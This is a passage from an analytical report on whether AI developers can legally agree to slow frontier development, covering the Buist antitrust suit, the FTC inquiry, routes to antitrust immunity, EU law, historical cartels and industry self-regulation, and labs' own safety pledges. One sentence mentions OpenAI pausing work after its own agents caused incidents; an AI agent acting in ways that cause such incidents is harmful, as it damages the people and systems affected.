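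The lawyers also argued that the First Amendment protected their boycott as a political protest. The Court disagreed, partly because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition among them, but these lawyers had restrained trade themselves until the law changed. AI developers may therefore campaign together for a statute that slows them all down, but they may not agree to slow down to pressure Congress into passing one.

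Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a pause triggered by a failed safety test. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale. The engineers even made the developers' central claim, that competition prevents each firm from being careful. A judge who believed that millions of lives were at stake might find a way around the precedent, but a company's lawyers could not assure their client that this would happen.

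Legal risk also weakens an agreement that courts might eventually uphold. Suppose that expected legal costs take 2 per period from each firm until the agreement breaks down. Mutual restraint is then worth 8. A firm that cheats earns 14, because cheating does not cancel its liability for having agreed. The required discount factor rises from 0.5 to

(14 − 8)/(14 − 4) = 0.6.

The Justice Department also lets the first cartel member to confess escape prosecution, and the law reduces the damages that member owes. If confessing removed all of a cheating firm's liability, cheating would again be worth 16, and the required discount factor would be (16 − 8)/(16 − 4) ≈ 0.67. At a legal cost of 6 per period, restraint yields no more than racing, and no agreement can hold.

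### Rules that a profession sets for itself

In the engineers' case, the Court said that a profession's ethical rules may regulate and promote competition, and that the rule of reason then applies. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, draws on this to identify three conditions for the more lenient test. A professional body has to issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it should correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge professional work. A body like the American Medical Association could plausibly meet these conditions with a rule that forbids its members to build unsafe AI.

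*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) supports this approach. The association had restricted how dentists advertised discounts and quality, and the FTC found the rules illegal after a brief examination. The Supreme Court required a fuller examination, because patients find it hard to compare dentists and the rules might have prevented misleading claims.

The paper claims only that there is a colorable argument for judging such a rule under the rule of reason, not that the rule would be legal. AI engineers have no body that licenses and disciplines them, as doctors and lawyers do, and a group that three employers created would look more like a trade association. The rule's legality and effect also depend on how it defines "unsafe". If the word meant "above a certain capability", the rule would directly limit output and fail the paper's own test. Defining it as "without adequate testing"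 might let the rule pass, but the rule would then slow a careful company very little.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit over pacing came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI under its new name) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

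The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which they improve competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that they have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day.

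The plaintiffs also cite the companies' statements about antitrust law. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have reason to stop discussing their legal doubts in public.

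The plaintiffs claim that subscribers receive less for their money than competition would have given them. According to the Associated Press, they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to rivals choosing "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This objection closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

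The case has clear weaknesses. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but neither he nor Musk accepted a speed limit, so a judge may find that they held similar opinions but did not commit to a common scheme. The plaintiffs cite the July letter from laboratory employees as an early sign of coordination, but its signatories were asking the US government for help, and the First Amendment protects such requests. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement slowed something down. This may be difficult, because OpenAI paused some work after its own agents caused incidents, and Anthropic has presented its November delay as its own decision.

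Damages would be hard to calculate, because nobody knows what the missing improvements would have been worth. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less to ten million people for six months, they would lose $60 million. Trebled, that would be $180 million, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Damages of that size would threaten the companies less than an injunction that forbade them to coordinate.

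SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. By early December, the press had reported no ruling on the central question of whether the complaint states a valid claim.

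A second group of plaintiffs wants the opposite result. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that four nonprofits sued the same companies and Meta under California's unfair competition law on 12 November, asking a state court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a judge are not conspiring. A settlement that the five negotiated together would be legally riskier, because the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that an agreement does not escape antitrust law merely by settling a lawsuit.

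### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is also investigating AI companies, but apparently not for coordinating. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an investigation into the potential dangers of the laboratories' technology. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands (a type of subpoena), each more than 50 pages long. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

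Curi's unnamed source said the investigation focused on possible violations of consumer protection law, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. None of these accounts mentions an agreement among rivals.

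The FTC also enforces antitrust law, so it could open a second inquiry. Even if it does not, its interest in METR matters for monitoring, because an evaluator that tells each developer whether the others are keeping an agreement would hold the records an antitrust investigator would want.

### How the companies could obtain legal cover

By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion.

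Officials' encouragement alone could not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), large oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol from independent refiners in the Midwest to keep prices up. They argued that federal officials had known about and supported the buying during the New Deal, when a statute allowed industries to adopt codes with the President's approval. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it and the companies had not followed that procedure.

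The ruling matters in 2026 because much of the government's involvement has been informal. The White House reportedly told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree on standards among themselves, and the head of the antitrust division offered to meet with AI labs. Neither step follows a procedure that Congress created for granting immunity, and the companies have four better options.

Advice from the enforcers is the easiest to obtain. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC began a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors, and Felstead notes that several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. Madhavi Singh recommends this for AI in ProMarket and notes that the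 department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate during the Covid-19 pandemic. A letter makes a federal case less likely but does not rule one out. It also does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers in *Buist* could have sued anyway.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge the joint ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, such as a joint pause. Since 2004 the Act has also protected standards bodies that are open, balanced and run by consensus, but not the companies that take part in them.

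Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 could protect developers that agree to slow down. It lets the President, or an official acting for him, invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that supports national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and the government supervises the meetings and keeps records. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including those brought by private plaintiffs.

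The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 for makers and distributors of medical supplies. Such agreements usually help increase supply, so a president would have to explain why slower AI development also serves national defence. President Trump opposes slowing down, so he is unlikely to do that for now.

Finally, Congress could write a new exemption. It would have to cover agreements on speed explicitly, and it would have to override state antitrust laws so that California and other states could not still sue. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since complying with a legal duty is plainly not a conspiracy. Developers would then not need a private agreement that might violate antitrust law.

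### European law

Immunity from American antitrust law would not protect the companies in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to foreign firms whose agreements affect the European market. It prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including agreements to limit or control "technical development". A joint limit on training fits that description closely. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and in 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen for agreeing not to compete on cleaner diesel technology.

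Article 101 also exempts an agreement if the firms can show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes accepted other public purposes as justifications. In *Wouters* (2002), it let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But in *European Superleague* (2023), it refused to extend this reasoning to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, which might include a joint slowdown.

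### What the companies can do without government

The legal risk depends on what the companies promise one another, so Lehane and Felstead can both be right about the need for permission. The table ranks five designs for an agreement from least to most risky under American law.

| Design | How a court would probably judge it | Legally possible without government? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Outside Section 1 | Yes |
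| Shared safety research | Rule of reason | Yes |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason, unless they limit output or shut out rivals | Probably, for testing and incident reports |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Uncertain | Doubtful, if one firm's failed test stops the others |
| Formal joint pause or speed limit | Illegal per se, or very hard to defend | Not safely |

A company that decides on its own to delay may announce the delay, publish its safety results and explain its reasons, and a rival may then decide for itself how to respond. Holland & Knight also notes that embedded evaluators do not require competitors to coordinate, so companies can carry out the first step of Amodei's plan under existing law.

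Shared research becomes legally risky when companies exchange commercial secrets or leave competitors out. Singh raises both objections to Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies early access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they could fix security flaws. Companies outside the group could not secure their products as soon, and the exchange of sensitive information could be illegal by itself. A private exchange of training schedules would be harder to defend than a project to fix software. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic avoided part of this problem by publishing their log-perplexity figures.

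Standards are lawful only if companies do not use them against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court denied the conduit makers antitrust immunity. It recognised that any product standard is partly an agreement not to make certain products, and that courts tolerate standards when experts judge the merits under procedures that guard against bias. The planned Standards Authority could meet this test if outsiders such as Meta had a fair say. Rules on incident reports would then carry little antitrust risk, but checkpoints that kept a developer from training its next model would carry much more.

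Felstead considers a mutual auditor more defensible than a direct agreement because each developer signs its own contract. But under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one developer's failed test also stops the others' work, so the contracts together restrain output. The auditor could reduce the antitrust risk by publishing the failure and leaving each developer free to continue, but developers would then lose the assurance that their rivals would stop too, which made the scheme attractive.

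A formal pause carries the most antitrust risk because, as Felstead argues, the features that would make it work also prove that the agreement exists. A written commitment gives rivals a reason to rely on the firm that made it, but it also gives plaintiffs the terms of the agreement. A duty to notify the others shortens the time a firm can benefit from cheating, but it creates a record of communication among competitors. Penalties make cheating less attractive, but in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court counted a trade group's private tribunals and fines against it. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if developers drop these features and each company decides for itself under public pressure, but he agrees with Anthropic that a company pausing alone would achieve little.

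## What happened to private restraint agreements in other industries

Companies in many other industries have tried to restrain themselves jointly, whether legally or illegally. Price cartels provide the most evidence, because economists have studied hundreds of them. A few industries have also made promises about safety, health or the environment, which are closer to what AI developers are considering.

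### How long cartels last and why they end

Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) compared studies of cartels since the nineteenth century. The average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies, and the typical cartel lasted five or six years. Many collapsed within a year, but others lasted for decades. A cartel in the pesticide aluminium phosphide broke up in 1990 after less than a year because a major producer refused to cooperate. De Beers' diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

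These figures may overstate how well cartels hold together. Economists can study only cartels that left records, mostly ones that prosecutors caught or that were legal at the time. Many failed attempts left none. Some cartels also formally continued long after they had stopped affecting prices. But secret cartels that nobody caught may have lasted longer than the ones in the samples. The highest average, ten years, comes from Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported.

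International cartels between the world wars are a better guide to AI. Their members generally assumed that their contracts were legal but that no court would enforce them. AI developers that obtained only an antitrust waiver would be in the same position. Suslow studied 71 of these cartels. The 28 that the Second World War did not interrupt lasted 3.7 years on average, which is longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

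In nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined closely, cheating ended fewer than one in ten cartels, although it is the main danger in the two-firm game. New competitors ended just over a third, disputes over terms about a quarter, and war and legal action together another quarter. Other studies attribute between 24 and 59 per cent of break-ups to internal conflict, but they count cheating and disputes over terms together. If AI developers are like other firms, new competitors and disputes over terms threaten their agreement at least as much as cheating does.

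Successful cartels prevented cheating mostly by making it visible. In seven of the nineteen industries, members sold through a joint agency, which left them little opportunity to undercut one another. European makers of paperboard sent regular reports on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss trust company, which returned only the combined figures. An evaluator who told AI developers only whether a rival had exceeded an agreed limit would protect their secrets in much the same way. The European Commission, however, treated Fides's reports as support for an illegal cartel.

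Cartels also used penalties that cost them less than a price war. Citric acid makers compared their sales at the end of each year, and any company that had exceeded its quota had to buy acid the following year from one that had fallen short. In the two-firm game, a firm gains 6 by cheating. If its discount factor is 0.9, having to pay about 6.7 in the next period is enough to deter it. The firm would rather pay than refuse, because a permanent race would lower its payoff by 6 in every period, a discounted total of 60. A developer that exceeded a capability limit could compensate its rivals by delaying its next model until they had caught up. This would punish the developer without starting a race, but the developer would have to be willing to give up its lead.

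*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2011), a later statistical study, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. It concluded that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble as well as a cause, but the result is discouraging for an AI agreement that relies on developers threatening to resume racing if a rival cheats. The study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, whereas market interest rates did not. A developer that is running out of money may therefore be the most likely to defect, even if its rivals are patient.

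Having few members helped cartels last less than theory suggests. Among the American cartels Richard Posner studied, 52 per cent of those with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. Large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them, and very small groups may not have needed an explicit agreement. So the small number of frontier developers is an advantage, but it does not replace an organisation that can monitor them and settle disputes.

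### Railroads and the cost of false alarms

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal, since Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890. It had between three and five members at a time, according to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013). The committee set an official rate and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic. Newspapers published statistics on its operation every week.

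A railroad in the cartel could secretly offer a shipper a discount. Its rivals would then carry less grain, but they also carried less when demand fell or when ships on the Great Lakes took their business. If they suspected cheating, they cut their own rates for a time and then returned to the official rate. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, concluded that changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the weekly prices, and that the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars.

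According to contemporary reports, the railroads kept to the agreement in 203 of 328 weeks, or 62 per cent, while Porter's method gives 75 per cent. Adherence fell after a new railroad, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in the middle of 1883. In the reports, it dropped from 78 per cent of weeks between 1880 and 1883 to 34 per cent between 1884 and April 1886. Porter's estimates fall less, from 82 to 63 per cent. The new railroad cannot explain all the lapses, because adherence was also poor in 1881, before it entered.

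Researchers have since looked for what set off the price wars. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory that firms retaliate after unexpected falls in demand. It found little evidence that wars followed signs that a particular railroad had cheated, such as an unusually large share of the traffic. Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the wars to surprises in the New York grain market. The railroads seem to have punished one another mainly for events outside their control.

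The railroads could risk starting a price war over a false alarm because the war cost them some profit and then ended. AI developers that began racing over a false alarm might not be able to restore their agreement, and the models they had built in the meantime would still exist. Levenstein and Suslow call the railroad cartels the least stable in their case studies, with agreements that lasted 1.7 years on average. Scholars often cite the railroads' repeated failures to explain why, in 1887, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could use state power to do what the railroads had not managed voluntarily.

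### The distillers' broadcast ban

American distillers kept advertisements for spirits off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. They belonged to the trade association now called the Distilled Spirits Council, and in 1996 the companies on its policy board sold about 90 per cent of US spirits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* notes that no documented history explains the ban. Thomas Hemphill, in the magazine *Regulation* (1998), describes it as a concession to people angered by the repeal of Prohibition.

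The liquor industry's voluntary ban on television advertising lasted for decades with almost no enforcement. Anyone with a television could see a violation, but somebody still had to object. Allied Domecq advertised a brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years before Seagram's campaign and attracted much less controversy, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. When Seagram first tested the ban with a spot on cable television, it called the spot a message during a sponsored event, which the industry's code allowed. Nobody had contacted the industry council's review committee about the spot, according to an earlier article in the Los Angeles Times (1996).

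The distillers' agreement not to advertise on television probably cost them little at first. Advertising by one brand of whiskey partly cancels out advertising by another, so all the brands save money if none advertises there. The agreement also gave Congress less reason to pass a stricter rule. But brewers and winemakers had never joined it. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44 to 29 per cent of the alcohol market while beer rose from 45 to 59 per cent. By 1996 the distillers were selling about a third fewer cases than in 1979.

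In the autumn of 1995, a 27-page memorandum by Seagram's executives set out a plan to abandon the ban. They chose to begin advertising quietly on cable and local stations. In June 1996 a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, broadcast a commercial for the company's Crown Royal whisky. Another distiller soon followed, and on 7 November the council's board voted unanimously to end the ban.

Seagram did not need to hide, because it did not mind if the other distillers advertised too. The two-firm game shows why this is fatal to an agreement. If mutual restraint earns each firm *R* instead of 10, the required discount factor is

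(16 − *R*)/(16 − 4).

If *R* falls from 10 to 7, the requirement rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Once *R* falls to 4, restraint is worth no more than open competition, so the threat of competition can't sustain it. Outsiders can reduce *R* without breaking any promise. If developers outside an AI agreement took enough of its members' customers, the members might openly abandon it together, no matter how well they could monitor one another.

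The largest television networks maintained the restraint for a time after the distillers had given it up. ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor commercials. Broadcasters had a reason not to provoke new rules on alcohol, because brewers had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. NBC agreed to carry liquor advertisements but later withdrew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. By then, more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes had accepted them. The networks' refusals show that a supplier can maintain a limit its customers have abandoned, but only while other suppliers also refuse to serve those customers.

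President Clinton urged the distillers to restore the ban, but the Federal Communications Commission split two to two on whether to investigate. The FTC (1999) reviewed the alcohol industry's remaining codes on advertising to young people and recommended that outsiders check compliance.

### Nuclear inspectors and chemical companies

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They promised to meet its operating standards and to let its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants. Joseph Rees's "Hostages of Each Other" (1994) describes how INPO disclosed the grades to the assembled chief executives but not to the public, so that a badly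 run company was embarrassed in front of its peers.

US nuclear plant operators had three reasons to take the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously. First, an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all, and if the damage exceeds that plant's own liability insurance, federal law makes every operator contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Second, the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and has used INPO's grades in setting premiums. Third, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant.

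The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not correct the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that peer pressure worked largely because utilities knew that the NRC could intervene if it failed.

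American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. They also had fewer emergency shutdowns. Researchers cannot easily separate INPO's contribution from that of the NRC, which tightened its rules after the accident. The operators also had little to lose by helping one another, because most were regional monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers. Many plants were later sold to companies in competitive electricity markets, and Catherine Hausman found in "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014) that safety at those plants did not deteriorate. But those companies competed to sell the same electricity from existing reactors, not to be the first to invent a more powerful reactor.

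In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, adopted the Responsible Care programme and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies. In the early years, they assessed themselves, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

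"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members improved their environmental performance no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. Without audits or penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements.

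Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. "Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents" (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent, possibly because an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, whereas few people notice ordinary emissions. AI developers may likewise work harder to prevent visible incidents than to limit a danger that builds up unseen, such as a rapid advance in capability inside a company.

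An "AI Three Mile Island", as Trout calls it, might lead developers to found a body like INPO. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI already resembles INPO in some respects, but the reported plan includes neither a shared insurer nor a regulator that could close a laboratory. The authority could therefore turn out more like Responsible Care, especially if its members assess themselves.

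### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In April 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking soy in European animal feed, including feed for McDonald's chickens, to deforestation in the Amazon. McDonald's and other European buyers pressed the traders who supplied them to act. On 24 July, two trade associations promised that their members, who handled about 90 per cent of the soy from the Brazilian Amazon, would not buy soy grown on land cleared there after that date. The traders later moved the cut-off to July 2008 and in 2016 extended the agreement indefinitely.

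This promise was unusually easy to check. Satellite images showed which fields had replaced forest, even if the farmer or trader didn't cooperate, and environmental groups reviewed the results with the traders. Farms that broke the rule went on a list of suppliers the traders would not buy from. A trader that ignored the list risked losing European customers.

"Brazil's Soy Moratorium" (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium, compared with about 1 per cent by 2014. Deforestation was also falling for other reasons, including stricter enforcement of Brazilian law. "Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium Reduced Deforestation" (Heilmayr et al., 2020) tried to separate these causes and estimated that the moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, with a margin of error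 of 9,000. Farmers continued to clear natural vegetation for soy in the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover.

The traders gave up fairly little, because they could buy soy from land that farmers had already cleared. Much of the cost fell on farmers who could legally clear part of their land but could not sell the soy they grew there. These farmers had not agreed to the moratorium, and they had political allies. The state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law in 2024 to withdraw tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law.

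In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered the traders to suspend the agreement while it investigated whether they had formed a buyers' cartel. It later postponed the order until January 2026, when the Mato Grosso law was also due to take effect. Early that month ABIOVE, which represents the largest traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium. Members left once the state had made it expensive to stay, even though the monitoring still worked and cheating had not destroyed the agreement.

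An AI slowdown would also hurt people who had not agreed to it, such as customers waiting for better models. The subscribers who sued Anthropic and its rivals in *Buist* are an early example. But satellite monitoring has no good equivalent in AI, since outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips are computing.

### Carmakers that agreed to do less

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free and, allegedly, to install new devices only on agreed dates. Sharing the patents meant that no company could gain an advantage over the others by inventing a device, though the companies presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public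 problem.

According to the government, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent manufacturers, and this approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers met the earlier deadline with their own equipment. They settled the government's case in October 1969 without admitting guilt and accepted a court order that forbade them to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

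German carmakers did something similar four decades later. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings on the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. In July 2021, the European Commission found that from June 2009 to October 2014 they had coordinated the size of the tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. It also found that they had assured one another that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

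Neither group needed much enforcement. Better pollution controls cost money, and most buyers could not see the benefit, so a carmaker had little reason to break the agreement. Competitors find it much easier to agree to spend less on the public's safety than to give up sales for it. AI developers could do the same through a common testing standard if it assured each of them that no rival would test more thoroughly. Karpf's suspicion of rivals that set their own limits therefore has some historical support. An agreement is more credible if its members have to give something up and each remains free to take more precautions than it requires.

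The patent agreement also complicates Gan's finding that laboratories would slow down if they published every discovery about capabilities. Sharing may reduce the incentive to discover anything, which would help if it slowed capabilities research but do harm if it slowed safety research. Developers that want to share safety findings would need another reason to keep producing them, such as a test that a model must pass before release.

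### Where AI differs

Of the seven agreements in the table, those that lasted more than a decade either required little sacrifice from their members or had a powerful outside backer.

| Agreement | Members | Monitoring | Penalty | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Executive Committee | 3–5 railroads | Weekly traffic statistics | Price wars | 1880–1886, with interruptions | Frequent breakdowns, more of them after a rival entered |
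| Distillers' broadcast ban | Most large distillers | Broadcasts open to all | Public criticism | 48 years on television | Members left openly after losing ground to beer |
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Inspections by peers | Peer pressure, insurance costs, NRC action | Since 1979 | Better operation, with a regulator's help |
| Responsible Care | US chemical association members | Self-assessment at first | Almost none at first | Since 1988 | No faster environmental improvement, probably fewer accidents |
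| Soy Moratorium | Traders with about 90% of Amazon soy | Satellites | Lost sales for farmers, pressure from buyers on traders | 2006 to January 2026 | Less deforestation until political and legal pressure drove traders out |
| US carmakers | 4 companies and their association | Joint technical work | None needed | 1953–1969, as alleged | Slower pollution control |
| German carmakers | 3 groups | Technical meetings | None needed | 2009–2014 | Less competition on cleaner diesel cars |

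Restraint would cost frontier developers much more than the broadcast advertising ban initially cost distillers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a slowdown would affect its main product, not just its advertising.

That product also changes much faster than grain transport or soy. A rule about land cleared after 2008 means the same thing every year, while a limit on AI capability may need a new test whenever developers find a new training method. Levenstein and Suslow report that in the electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s, makers of standard switchgear could take turns winning orders by a formula, but makers of turbine generators, whose orders were large and irregular, had to keep talking to one another. AI developers would probably also need to keep talking, which would give them more occasions to quarrel over terms and give antitrust lawyers more contact to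 examine.

No party to any of the seven agreements could have won its market permanently by breaking the agreement. A railroad that cut its rates gained traffic only until the others responded, and Seagram's rivals remained free to run their own commercials. The bromine agreement came closer to the situation that AI developers fear. The American company Dow had agreed to stay out of markets reserved for a German cartel, but it began selling there once war made it clear that the Germans could no longer export from Europe and so could not retaliate. A developer that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead would have the same reason to stop honouring an agreement.

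Finally, AI developers may have few chances to learn. The railroads received new figures every week during the 328 weeks that economists have studied. A developer that produced a new generation of models every six months would go through only about a dozen generations in that time. Many cartels also needed several attempts before they succeeded. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade before they formed a cartel with effective controls in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. If the first AI agreement collapses into a race, its members may not get the chance to design a better one.

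## What AI developers have done with their own safety promises

No group of AI developers has announced an agreement on how fast to develop AI, so there is none to study. But individual laboratories have made safety promises since 2018, and some became hard to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory with no products. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

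If every laboratory kept such a promise, the leader would have no rivals to race, and much of the danger in Gan's model would disappear. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI, and it left the form of the help to be settled case by case. In November 2023, the directors who had dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to later testimony by Ilya Sutskever, who was one of them. The talks failed, and they arose from a dispute over who should run OpenAI, not from a finding that Anthropic was about to build AGI. In 2026, leaders of several laboratories warned that superintelligence might be near, and OpenAI kept competing with all of them. This is consistent with its promise if it believes that no rival is both close enough and careful enough, and outsiders cannot prove that it doesn't believe this.

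OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

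### The six-month pause that no laboratory took

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose it.

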